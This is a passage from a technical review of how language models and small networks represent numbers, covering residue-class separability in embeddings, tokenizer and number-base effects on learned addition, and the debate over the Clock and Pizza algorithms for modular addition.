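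The condition number of S_W fell at the same time, from 8,569 to 1,048. This drop alone cannot explain the improvement, since separability also depends on how the class means line up with the noise. A change of coordinates takes that into account. Replace every embedding e(n) with Ae(n), where A is an invertible matrix. A linear classifier can compensate by replacing each weight vector w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw, which leaves all its scores unchanged. After a projection that makes S_W invertible, we can choose

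A = S_W^(−1/2),

which turns the within-class scatter into the identity matrix and makes the condition number exactly 1. The best linear classifier is no more accurate than before.

The harmonic power of the rescaled embeddings equals N·Tr(S_W⁻¹S_B), which is N times the sum of the Fisher ratios over a full set of discriminant directions. It would also be useful to probe the LSTM after this rescaling, because a score that rose well above chance would mean the original probe had missed a signal along low-variance directions.

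Why residual connections help is still unclear. One possibility involves the shared embedding table. Suppose the current token is m, and that residual connections bypass every layer. Ignoring any final normalisation, the network's last internal vector is then e(m) plus the contributions of the layers, so the score for the next token n is

e(n) · e(m) + (terms from the layers).

Training can now adjust the inner product of two embeddings directly, according to how often one token follows the other. Word embedding methods do something similar with nearby words. Without residual connections, everything the LSTM learns about m must pass through all its layers before affecting the prediction.

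Training the residual LSTM with separate tables for input and output would test this idea, because e(n) and e(m) would no longer come from the same table. If the idea is right, much of the improvement should disappear. Even with residual connections, the LSTM scores well below the transformer at T = 5 and T = 10. Unlike the other three networks, it has no normalisation layers and is trained with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero. Adding normalisation, removing dropout and matching the number of parameters, one at a time, would show how much each contributes to the remaining gap.

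### How peaks and separability develop during training

In the transformer, harmonic power and probe accuracy rise together. Fu and colleagues tracked both through training for T = 2, 5 and 10 and found that they increased smoothly. Small networks trained on modular addition can instead memorise their training examples first and learn a general solution much later, an abrupt change known as grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, since a language model is continually trained on new text instead of a fixed set of sums.

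The LSTM and the Unigram Replace model develop peaks without separability, so growing peaks do not always make the classes separable, even though these curves alone might suggest that they do. Harmonic power can also rise just because all the embeddings get longer. Fisher's ratio does not depend on overall length, so it would be more informative to follow over time.

Because the rise is smooth, a network with a lower score may be learning the same structure more slowly. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, so the scores compare the architectures at only one point in training. Longer runs could show whether the differences last, particularly for the LSTM with residual connections.

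### Learning addition from different starting points

If separable residue classes help with arithmetic, a model that already has them should learn addition faster. Fu and colleagues took the transformer trained on ordinary text and the one trained with Unigram Replace, and trained both further on addition with 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The model trained on ordinary text learned markedly faster. They present this as a sign that the differences in probe scores matter for later tasks.

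The experiment cannot isolate the effect of separability, because the two models differ in everything they could have learned about numbers. The ordinary text contains prices, dates, tables and lists in numerical order. Since FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, it probably also contains worked sums. Unigram Replace replaces each number in "2 + 3 = 5" with a random one. It also breaks the relation between the parts of a long number, so the second model was never trained on a meaningful number above 999. To learn 6-digit addition, it must first learn that two adjacent number tokens can form a single number.

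The models' later layers also differ. Those of the first model may already compare numbers, copy digits or track position within a number, whereas the second model's training did little to reward these abilities. Any of them could help a model learn addition faster, even if residue classes played no part.

Better experiments would change only the embeddings. One could make two copies of the ordinary model, then remove the differences between the residue-class means for T = 10 from one copy's embeddings and an equal amount of variation along other directions from the other's. The later layers would start out identical. If the residue classes help, the first copy should learn addition more slowly. Further training might restore the missing structure unless the experimenters froze the embeddings.

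The other training conditions could provide an easier but weaker test. Their κ ranges from 28.8% to 77.2%, so one could check whether models with higher κ learn addition faster. The Swap Numbers model, for example, might learn faster than the Isolate-1 model despite its lower κ, because it has seen number tokens next to each other. Knowledge of how long numbers work would then explain learning speed better than separability does. If learning speed did follow κ, the cause would still be uncertain, because models with higher κ have generally had access to more information about numbers.

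### Scale, corpus and replication

All of these language models have roughly 200 to 300 million parameters and were trained on the same English corpus with the same tokenizer. The data perturbation experiments used only the transformer trained with Muon. Since the effect of the optimizer depends on the architecture, the effect of removing information might depend on it too. Mamba-2 or a larger transformer could rely on the surrounding words to a different degree.

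Some results from these small models do not carry over to larger ones. At T = 3 the transformer is near chance, whereas Llama-3-8B scores 99.8%. This could be due to Llama's greater size or to its training data, which had about 15 trillion tokens, some 1,600 times as many as Fu and colleagues used. But larger models do not always score higher. At T = 10, GPT-2 scores 99.9% with 124 million parameters, while the transformer scores 85.4% with 320 million, so the transformer's score is not a limit for models of its size.

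All four networks also use one embedding table for both input and output. Llama-3-8B has separate tables, yet its input embeddings are almost perfectly separable at T = 2, 5 and 10, so sharing a table is not necessary for separability. Sharing may still affect how quickly small models acquire it.

No independent group appears to have repeated the training runs since they were published in April 2026. The models are public, and the card for the Isolate model lists intermediate checkpoints from 200 million tokens onwards, so others can repeat the probes without training anything. They would first need to check the attention mask, because the published descriptions of it conflict. According to the card, numbers in this model "cannot attend to context", but Fu and colleagues describe a mask that lets each number attend to the words before it in its segment. The card's download instructions point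 to a repository called "llama-isolate-old", so its description may belong to an earlier version of the experiment.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026), a later study of existing models, tests whether the directions with visible Fourier structure are the ones that affect a model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on just the causally important directions closest to the Fourier structure recovered most of the effect of intervening on the full set. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, it recovered less than half.

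## How tokenizer and number base shape models trained on addition

Addition problems lack the excess of round numbers and the verbal clues found in ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same design from random initial weights, using only examples of the form a + b = c. They found that training on arithmetic alone can also produce linearly separable residue classes. Whether it does depends on how the tokenizer splits the numbers.

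### One sum in three-digit tokens

Take the sum 457,812 + 128,345 = 586,157. With three digits per token, the model receives 457 and 812 for the first number and 128 and 345 for the second. The low tokens add up to 1,157, which has no token of its own. The low token of the answer is therefore 157, the remainder modulo 1,000, and a 1 carries over to the high tokens, where 457 + 128 + 1 = 586. In general, each token of the answer is

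c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where i counts tokens from the right, starting at 0. The carry γ_i is 0 or 1, and γ_0 = 0. If the low tokens are evenly distributed, almost half of all pairs go past 999 and wrap around.

Sums that fit into one token never wrap around. As Fu and colleagues point out, the examples would look the same modulo 1,000 as modulo 1,111, so they give the model no reason to group numbers by remainder. A model could solve this task with embeddings that contain no repetition at all. Suppose the number n has coordinates (n, −n²/2), and the later layers turn the two inputs into the vector (s, 1), where s = a + b. The score of a possible answer c is then

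cs − c²/2 = s²/2 − (s − c)²/2,

which is highest at c = s. This table gives the right answer to every sum, yet no linear classifier could find the last digit of more than about 12% of the numbers in it.

Wrapping around doesn't require periodic embeddings either. The model has to work out the carry anyway, and it could then subtract 1,000 from every sum above 999. The formula makes periodic embeddings useful, but only training runs can show whether models learn them.

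### Nine-digit and three-digit addition

Fu and colleagues trained each model on 3 billion tokens, with two random seeds for each optimizer, and computed the loss only on the answer. In 9-digit addition, the numbers have one to nine digits. In 3-digit addition, every number and every sum is a single token. Only 500,500 pairs of numbers meet this condition, so training repeats each pair about a thousand times.

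| | 9-digit addition | 3-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per number | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Fourier spectrum | same peaks with Muon and AdamW | varies with optimizer and seed |
| κ at T = 2, 5 and 10 | near-perfect | near chance |
| Circular probe accuracy at T = 10 | 84% | 11% |

The 9-digit models learned smoothly and reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums. Their embeddings separated remainders modulo 5 almost perfectly, whereas the transformer trained on text had a κ of 63.5%.

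The 3-digit runs had different results. With one seed, both optimizers reached 100% accuracy on the training sums. AdamW's accuracy on new sums stayed low until it jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, more than halfway through training. With the other seed, AdamW never fully learned the training sums, and its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance. Muon produced peaks, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10.

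The run that generalised late learned to add pairs that were not in its training data, although Fu and colleagues report a κ near chance at every modulus for 3-digit addition. A low probe score on the embeddings therefore doesn't show that a model cannot add.

The two tasks also differ in how often examples repeat. A model can memorise half a million sums over a thousand passes, but there are far too many 9-digit sums for that. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the tokenizer, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same 6-digit addition task with two tokenizers, one that split numbers into groups of three digits and one that gave most numbers a single token. Only the three-digit tokenizer led to the peaks and to separable classes.

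This is better evidence that the tokenizer matters, but the second tokenizer also needs up to a million number tokens. With the same number of examples, each token would occur roughly a thousand times less often, so its embedding would get less training. Fu and colleagues do not give the accuracy of these models on addition, so the single-token model may have failed to learn the task. A cleaner test would keep a thousand single-token numbers and compare ordinary sums with sums modulo 1,000. The vocabulary and example length would then be the same, and only the wraparound would differ.

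### Input and output tokens

A tokenizer affects the format of both a model's input and its output. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* varied the two separately in four-layer transformers trained on sums up to 999. The models took either whole numbers or single digits as input and produced answers in either format, with single-digit output starting from the last digit. Training curves depended mostly on the output format. Models that output one digit at a time learned faster and more reliably with either input format.

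The accuracies of the five best models in each condition show a less clear pattern. Models that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 98.9%, and those that did the reverse scored 98.6%. Only the models that used whole numbers for both input and output were clearly worse, at 85.3%.

The output format also affected the hidden states at the equals sign, just before the answer. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, a linear probe could read only the next digit. In models that wrote it as a single token, all three digits were readable by the last layer, although the last digit was harder to read when the input numbers were also single tokens. A probe of the embeddings alone would therefore miss information about the last digit that single-token addition can produce in later layers.

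Numbers normally start with their highest digits, so in the six-digit example the model has to write 586 before 157 and must work out the carry before it writes the low token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* switched to this normal order, and information about later digits then appeared earlier. In models that read whole numbers and wrote digits, a linear probe's accuracy on the second digit of the answer rose from 12% to 69%.

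Small format changes can matter even when every digit already has its own token. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. Inserting a space token between digits raised the share of fully correct answers from 1% to 89%. The hidden state at the space before each answer digit represented the carry as an angle on a ring.

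Satariyan and colleagues also copied this state from one problem into another. In their best model, the answer changed to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases for one of the middle digits. This ring affects the output, but it encodes a carry the model has computed, whereas the rings in number embeddings encode a property of each number by itself.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

The wraparound at 1,000 does not obviously explain why the 9-digit models develop peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that, because these models also use their embedding table to score answers, the task pushes the table towards high harmonic power at period 1,000. They infer that harmonic power must also be substantial at the divisors of 1,000.

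This inference does not work for a table of 1,000 numbers. Each number is its own residue class modulo 1,000, so Φ_1000 is the total power above frequency zero. It is high for any table whose embeddings differ enough, including the parabola that solves single-token addition. High total power also does not imply peaks at particular periods. Excluding mirror images, only five of the 500 available frequencies are harmonics of 1/10, so a model that used a few random frequencies would usually miss all five.

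Another possible explanation is that Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1,234 becomes 123 and 4. In the sum 1,234 + 56 = 1,290, the last token of the answer is 0, which the model has to compute from 4 and the last digit of 56. Representing remainders modulo 10 is therefore directly useful. The formula with modulus 1,000 holds only if the tokens line up from the right, and many of the sums would not line up if Fu and colleagues used the tokenizer unchanged. Padding every number to nine digits with leading zeros would test this explanation, because all the tokens would then line up.

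### Other number bases

Fu and colleagues also trained models on 6-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. The table's final column assumes three digits per token in every base.

| Base | Moduli with near-perfect probes | Modulus of a three-digit token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 | 1,000 = 8 × 125 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 | 3,375 = 27 × 125 |
| 16 | none | 4,096 = 2¹² |

The result for base 15 shows that periods 2, 5 and 10 are not built into transformers, because changing the base can change the periods even when the architecture stays the same.

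In their appendix, Fu and colleagues say they believe the Chinese Remainder Theorem explains why base 16 fails. According to the theorem, if two numbers have no common factor other than 1, the remainders modulo each of them together determine the remainder modulo their product. Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into two independent problems, addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 5. To add 7 and 8, for example, note that 7 has remainder 1 modulo 2 and remainder 2 modulo 5, while 8 has remainders 0 and 3. Adding them separately gives remainders 1 and 0, and the only digit that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5, the last digit of 15. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is not the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor other than 1.

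The theorem identifies a real difference between base 10 and base 16, but it does not explain why a model would learn parity in one and not in the other. In both bases, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd. Similarly, the sum's remainder modulo 4 or 8 depends only on the two numbers' remainders for that modulus. The remainder modulo 8 determines the remainder modulo 4 and the parity, but nothing prevents a model from learning all three.

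The theorem also doesn't single out the periods that the successful models learned. For a three-digit token in base 10, it splits the problem into remainders modulo 8 and 125, but the observed peaks are at periods 2, 5 and 10. The explanation based on splitting from the left also fits base 16 poorly, because it would predict separable classes modulo 16.

Fu and colleagues report no addition accuracy for base 16. If the model never learned to add, its embeddings are weak evidence about which structure addition requires. If it did learn, it is another model that solves the task without the expected classes. Training on more bases would help test whether coprime factors are what matters. If they are, bases 9 and 25 should fail to produce separable classes, as base 16 did, while base 14 should produce them modulo 2, 7 and 14.

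### From an ordered line to a ring

Smaller networks make it easier to study how addition shapes embeddings. Yao and colleagues gave each number from 1 to 40 a 128-dimensional embedding. Their network adds the embeddings of two numbers, sets negative coordinates to zero, and computes a score for each answer. They trained it on all 1,600 ordered pairs, once for ordinary addition and once for addition modulo 40. They held out no pairs, so the accuracy measures how well the network fits the pairs it was trained on, not whether it generalises.

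| Task | After 100 passes | After 1,100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | numbers in order along a line | odd and even numbers separate |
| Addition modulo 40 | all embeddings point nearly the same way | a ring on which neighbours differ by 19 |

The early pattern reflects which answers each number can lead to. In ordinary addition, 7 leads to answers from 8 to 47 and 8 to answers from 9 to 48, so they share 39 of their 40 answers. For two numbers m and n, the cosine similarity between their answer distributions is

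1 − |m − n|/40,

which falls steadily with distance and puts the numbers in order. Modulo 40, these distributions are identical for all numbers, so the embeddings have no reason to separate at this stage.

Later, the embeddings also reflect which partner leads to which answer. This influence starts out weak because its term in the gradient contains an extra factor of the embeddings' size, which is small at the beginning. Yao and colleagues break this information into frequencies by weighting the partners with a cosine that completes k cycles over the 40 numbers. Setting k = 0 gives back the early pattern. In ordinary addition, k = 20 matches the late embeddings best. The weights then alternate between 1 and −1, and the similarity becomes

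(−1)^(m−n) × (1 − |m − n|/40).

Numbers with the same parity now attract each other, and numbers with different parity repel each other. For addition modulo 40, the best match is k = 19, with similarity cos(2π × 19(m − n)/40). Two numbers that differ by 19 are only 9 degrees apart, so the ring runs 1, 20, 39, 18 and so on.

This ring is a problem for the explanation based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The modulus 40 has the coprime factors 8 and 5, yet this network did not learn period 2, 5 or 10. On the ring, the members of each residue class modulo 2, 5 or 10 are evenly spaced, so all the class means lie at its centre. If the ring were the whole embedding, a logistic probe would stay at chance for all three moduli, even though the network fits the task. The network is much smaller than those of Fu and colleagues, but it shows that a modulus with coprime factors isn't enough to produce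 separable classes.

The best-matching frequency changes with the random seed, so separating odd and even numbers is also only one possible outcome. Fu and colleagues' 3-digit models vary similarly.

Yao and colleagues also found the reverse case. They trained a model with attention but no feed-forward layer on addition modulo 40, and it failed to learn the sums even though its embeddings developed a clear mathematical structure. They report that both numbers receive equal attention in these tasks, which means the score of each answer is only the sum of one contribution from the first number and one from the second.

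Four sums show why this cannot work. Modulo 40, 20 + 20 and 40 + 40 both give 0, while 20 + 40 and 40 + 20 both give 20. To answer correctly, the model must score 0 above 20 for the first two sums and below 20 for the other two. But the later part of the network can only add the two numbers' contributions, and each pair of sums uses 20 and 40 once in each position. So whatever the embeddings are, the score for 0 minus the score for 20 must add up to the same total across each pair. Correct answers would require that total to be both positive and negative.

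## Whether the same circular embeddings can serve different algorithms

Several networks that learn modular addition perfectly have the same kind of circular embeddings, but researchers disagree about whether they add in the same way. The debate goes back to Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and worked out how it answered the rest.

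They found the numbers on circles at five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a lies at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The later layers add the two angles by means of trigonometric identities. If the inputs are at (x, y) and (x′, y′) on one of the circles, their sum is at

(xx′ − yy′, xy′ + yx′).

The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998. Different wrong answers score high at different frequencies, so adding the cosines widens the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one.

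Nanda and colleagues supported this account with the model's weights and activations, and with ablations, which delete part of a model to see what stops working. Deleting a key frequency made the predictions worse, while deleting the others did not. This is causal evidence that the model uses these waves, but weaker evidence of how it combines them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that the analysis described the inputs and outputs of the transformer's MLP layer, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs.

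### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They concluded that some networks use the procedure above, which they named Clock, and that others use a different one, which they named Pizza. Both procedures start from the same embedding.

The difference is easiest to see modulo 12 with frequency 1, where consecutive numbers lie 30 degrees apart. The pairs (3, 4) and (1, 6) both sum to 7, which lies at 210 degrees.

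Clock multiplies the inputs' coordinates, following the formula for adding angles. The number 3 is at (0, 1) and 4 is at (−0.5, 0.87), so the result is (−0.87, −0.5), the position of 7. The inputs 1 and 6 give the same point. The score of each answer c is the inner product of this point with the position of c, which is cos(30° × (7 − c)).

Pizza averages the two embeddings instead. The midpoint of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, 0.93), and the midpoint of 1 and 6 is (−0.07, 0.25). Both lie at 105 degrees, half of 210, but at different distances from the centre. In general, with w for the chosen frequency, the midpoint is

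cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The network then doubles the angle without changing the distance from the centre, and scores the answers as Clock does. The score of c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

All midpoints for the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, like a pizza. The midpoint of 9 and 10, which also sum to 7, is on the opposite side of the centre, at 285 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 570 degrees, which is again 210 after subtracting a full turn.

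| | (3, 4) | (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the inputs | 30° | 150° |
| Clock: score of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: lead over 6 and 8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pizza: score of 7 | 0.97 (cos 15°) | 0.26 (cos 75°) |
| Pizza: lead over 6 and 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

Clock has to multiply the inputs. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, while Yip and colleagues place it in the MLP when they summarise the same algorithm. Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), four absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately:

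α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 3 and 4, the result (α, β) is (−0.68, −0.35), which lies at 207 degrees, so 7 has the highest score.

Pizza fails when the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums modulo 12 are 8, 10 and 0. A second circle with twice the frequency solves this. On it, 1 and 7 both lie at 60 degrees, and 2 and 8 both lie at 120. If the network gives the highest score to the answer at the opposite angle on the first circle, it outputs 8 (at 240 degrees) for the first pair and 10 (at 300 degrees) for the second.

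Zhong and colleagues found three such additional circles in their main Pizza network, but by the end of training, deleting them reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They suggest that these circles helped early in training and that the network later used them less, although they remained in the embeddings.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of inputs and answer. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their similarity is 1.

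Differentiating the score of an ideal Clock with one circle gives gradients at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which is 0.87 for (3, 4) and −0.87 for (1, 6), and averages to zero over all pairs. The main Pizza network has a gradient symmetricity of 99.4%, almost exactly as predicted. The main Clock network has 33.4%, well above the ideal value of zero, so it may not be a pure Clock.

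Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It takes the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same difference, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A pure Pizza has a value of zero, because pairs with the same difference get the same score. The main Pizza network has 0.17 and the main Clock network 0.85. But the measure is undefined for an ideal Clock, which gives every correct answer the same score, so both standard deviations are zero. A high value therefore reflects how a real Clock network departs from the formula. Zhong and colleagues found an unexpected dependence on a + b in their Clock network.

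*The Clock and the Pizza* also distinguishes the two algorithms more directly, by keeping only one circle of the embedding and deleting the rest. The Pizza network's overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of a − b, as expected for that algorithm. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, so a fairly good fit is not enough to identify the algorithm.

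The main Clock network uses ordinary attention, while the main Pizza network uses constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with mixtures of the two and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to become Clocks. At a width of 1,024, eight times the usual width, even ordinary attention alone produced a Pizza after several attempts. Architecture therefore influences which algorithm develops but does not fully determine it.

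These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Other networks had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, such shapes appear when a plot pairs principal components from two different frequencies. A network may therefore use circular embeddings even when the plot doesn't show them.

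### A common procedure at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock, Pizza and plain MLPs all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem finds a number by intersecting residue classes. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller residue classes to intersect, so the paper replaces them with "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency.

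Suppose again that the answer is 7 modulo 12. The wave with frequency 1 that peaks at 7 is positive for 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With frequency 5, numbers that differ by 5 are neighbours on the circle, so the wave that peaks at 7 is positive for 0, 2, 5, 7 and 9. Both waves are positive only for 5, 7 and 9. Adding the two waves gives 7 a score of 2, gives 5 and 9 a score of 1, and gives every other number zero or less.

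A few frequencies are enough even for a large modulus n. The paper considers m frequencies chosen at random and asks when the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm. This happens with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes approximately m > ln n. For n = 113, the minimum is five frequencies, the number Nanda and colleagues found. This exact match is weak evidence, because the proof approximates the cosines and the result depends on the choice of ρ and δ. The logarithmic growth is better supported, because the number of frequencies in trained MLPs, Pizzas and Clocks follows it closely as the modulus increases.

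The paper also replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted sine waves. In the first layer, each replacement was the sum of one wave in a and one in b. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, for networks with either constant or ordinary attention. This is the best evidence that a first layer that doesn't multiply its inputs is enough for both kinds of network. However, the original Clock networks could still be using whatever the fitted waves left out.

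Clock and Pizza can share the common procedure and still be different algorithms in Zhong and colleagues' sense. Both end by adding waves that peak at the correct answer, but the abstract description does not specify how a network produces those waves. The paper describing the procedure says that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute them. Its appendix places the procedure at the level of the problem in neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves from how it solves it.

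### A shared disc in the first layer

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that networks with constant and ordinary attention implement the same algorithm through equivalent geometry. They study the values that enter the first MLP layer's neurons before ReLU, and group the neurons by frequency. Their theorem assumes that neuron i in a group with frequency f receives

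cos(θ_a + φ_i) + cos(θ_b + ψ_i),

where θ_a = 2πfa/n, θ_b = 2πfb/n, and φ_i and ψ_i are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. It also assumes that both phases have the same distribution, which the authors motivate by the fact that swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged. The theorem distinguishes two cases:

- If φ_i = ψ_i for every neuron, two coordinates determine all the neurons' inputs: (cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b). The pairs then fill a disc.
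- Otherwise, the neurons' inputs depend on four coordinates, (cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b, sin θ_b), and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring.

The proof expands each cosine with the angle-addition formula. With equal phases, the neuron receives

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ_i − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ_i,

so the inputs affect it only through the two sums. These sums are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, which makes the disc the geometry that Pizza predicts.

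The stated conditions need correcting. The theorem requires the pairs (φ_i, ψ_i) to cover an area, which excludes equal phases because those pairs lie on a line. Without that requirement, the second case is too broad, because if ψ_i equals φ_i plus the same offset for every neuron, the phases differ but the neurons' inputs still have only two independent coordinates and form a disc. The conclusions hold for equal phases and for independent ones, given enough neurons with varied phases.

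Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the Clock representation cannot occur under these assumptions. This follows from the assumed form of the neurons, since cos(θ_a + θ_b) is not the sum of a function of a and a function of b. The important question is therefore whether real networks satisfy the assumptions.

They examined the two main networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each network, two principal components account for more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and both networks show the same disc. They also found the disc in MLP-Add, which adds the two embeddings before its first layer. In MLP-Concat, which places the embeddings side by side, four components each account for about 25% of the variance, and the shape is a torus.

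They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. If the phases are equal, a should equal b in this pair. Most neurons came close to a = b in MLP-Add and in both kinds of transformer, but not in MLP-Concat. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from MLP-Concat.

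The two kinds of transformer still differ in ways that matter for the dispute. They are 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity by the same measure, although some individual networks overlap. According to the appendix, a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond partly to a wave in a + b, the kind of term Clock needs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak source of nonlinearity. The 99% figure does not show that the Clock network ignores this term, because a direction with little variance can still carry a useful signal.

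The published Clock network's behaviour is also hard to explain with a Pizza disc alone. If the network used only the disc, its accuracy should have depended on a − b when only one circle was kept, but it did not. Removing the wave in a + b from the network's neurons and repeating the one-circle experiment would test whether that wave prevented the dependence.

Studying new networks may not settle what the published ones do, because the two groups trained theirs differently. Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 2 and processed all the training pairs at once. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Adam with a different form of weight penalty and batches of 59 pairs.

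They reconcile MLP-Concat with the other networks by noting that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the projection loses information. On a circle of 12 numbers, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are at different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. MLP-Concat therefore doesn't have the problem that led Pizza to use additional circles, so treating the two geometries as equivalent overlooks a practical difference.

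### How an MLP doubles an angle

Yip and colleagues explain Pizza's doubling step as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. They studied transformers with constant attention and found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. If a neuron's phase for its input is φ, its phase for the output is very close to 2φ. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, its contribution to the score of answer c is proportional to

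ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ).

Integrating this expression over all phases gives exactly

(2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with a sum. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the sum. Its phase and the two inputs set the rectangle's height, and its weights set the width. The earlier calculation with four absolute values is a very coarse version that samples the curve at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which is why it gave 207 degrees instead of 210. The main network of Yip and colleagues has 512 neurons and four key frequencies, and the approximation error is between 3% and 5%.

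They also trained 150 other networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the integration errors were below 10%. The explanation therefore applies to many networks, although selecting these 100 makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is across all 151.

Unexpectedly, the output scores of the main network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. The network cannot be multiplying its inputs through attention, because its attention is constant. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in most neurons with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

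−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which helps most when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, like Pizza's additional circles.

If we give this term an illustrative weight of 0.4 in the example modulo 12, the score of 7 falls from 0.97 to 0.62 for (3, 4) and rises from 0.26 to 0.61 for (1, 6). The scores now look almost like Clock's, although the network only averaged the embeddings and took absolute values. Distance irrelevance can therefore misclassify a Pizza whose second wave is strong enough.

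This also helps explain why the Pizza formula fits poorly here but had a 99.2% fit in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, since keeping only one circle removes the waves at twice the frequency. The second wave may also be stronger in the newer networks because Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, which does less to suppress minor components.

### Local distortion in the original network

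Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reanalyzed the published network trained modulo 113. They kept one key frequency in the two embeddings, varied one input continuously, and measured how the MLP's contribution to the output changed at that frequency.

If we treat points in the plane as complex numbers, an ideal Clock multiplies its two inputs, so moving one input around a tiny circle moves the output around a tiny circle. A map with this property is called conformal. The Beltrami coefficient μ measures how far a map is from being conformal. When |μ| is between 0 and 1, the tiny circle becomes an ellipse whose long axis is (1 + |μ|)/(1 − |μ|) times its short one. When |μ| is greater than 1, the map also reverses orientation, like a mirror.

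Fuentes and colleagues compare the network with ideal multiplication and with a random map. Pizza's doubling step is another useful comparison. It sends a midpoint at distance r and angle t to distance r and angle 2t. This preserves the length of a small step away from the centre and doubles the length of a small sideways step, so every tiny circle becomes an ellipse with an axis ratio of 2, and |μ| is 1/3.

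| Map | Typical size of μ | Ratio of long to short axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Clock | 0 | 1 |
| Ideal Pizza | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trained network, five key frequencies | 0.30 to 0.45 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Network before training | 0.94 | – |
| Random map | 1 | – |

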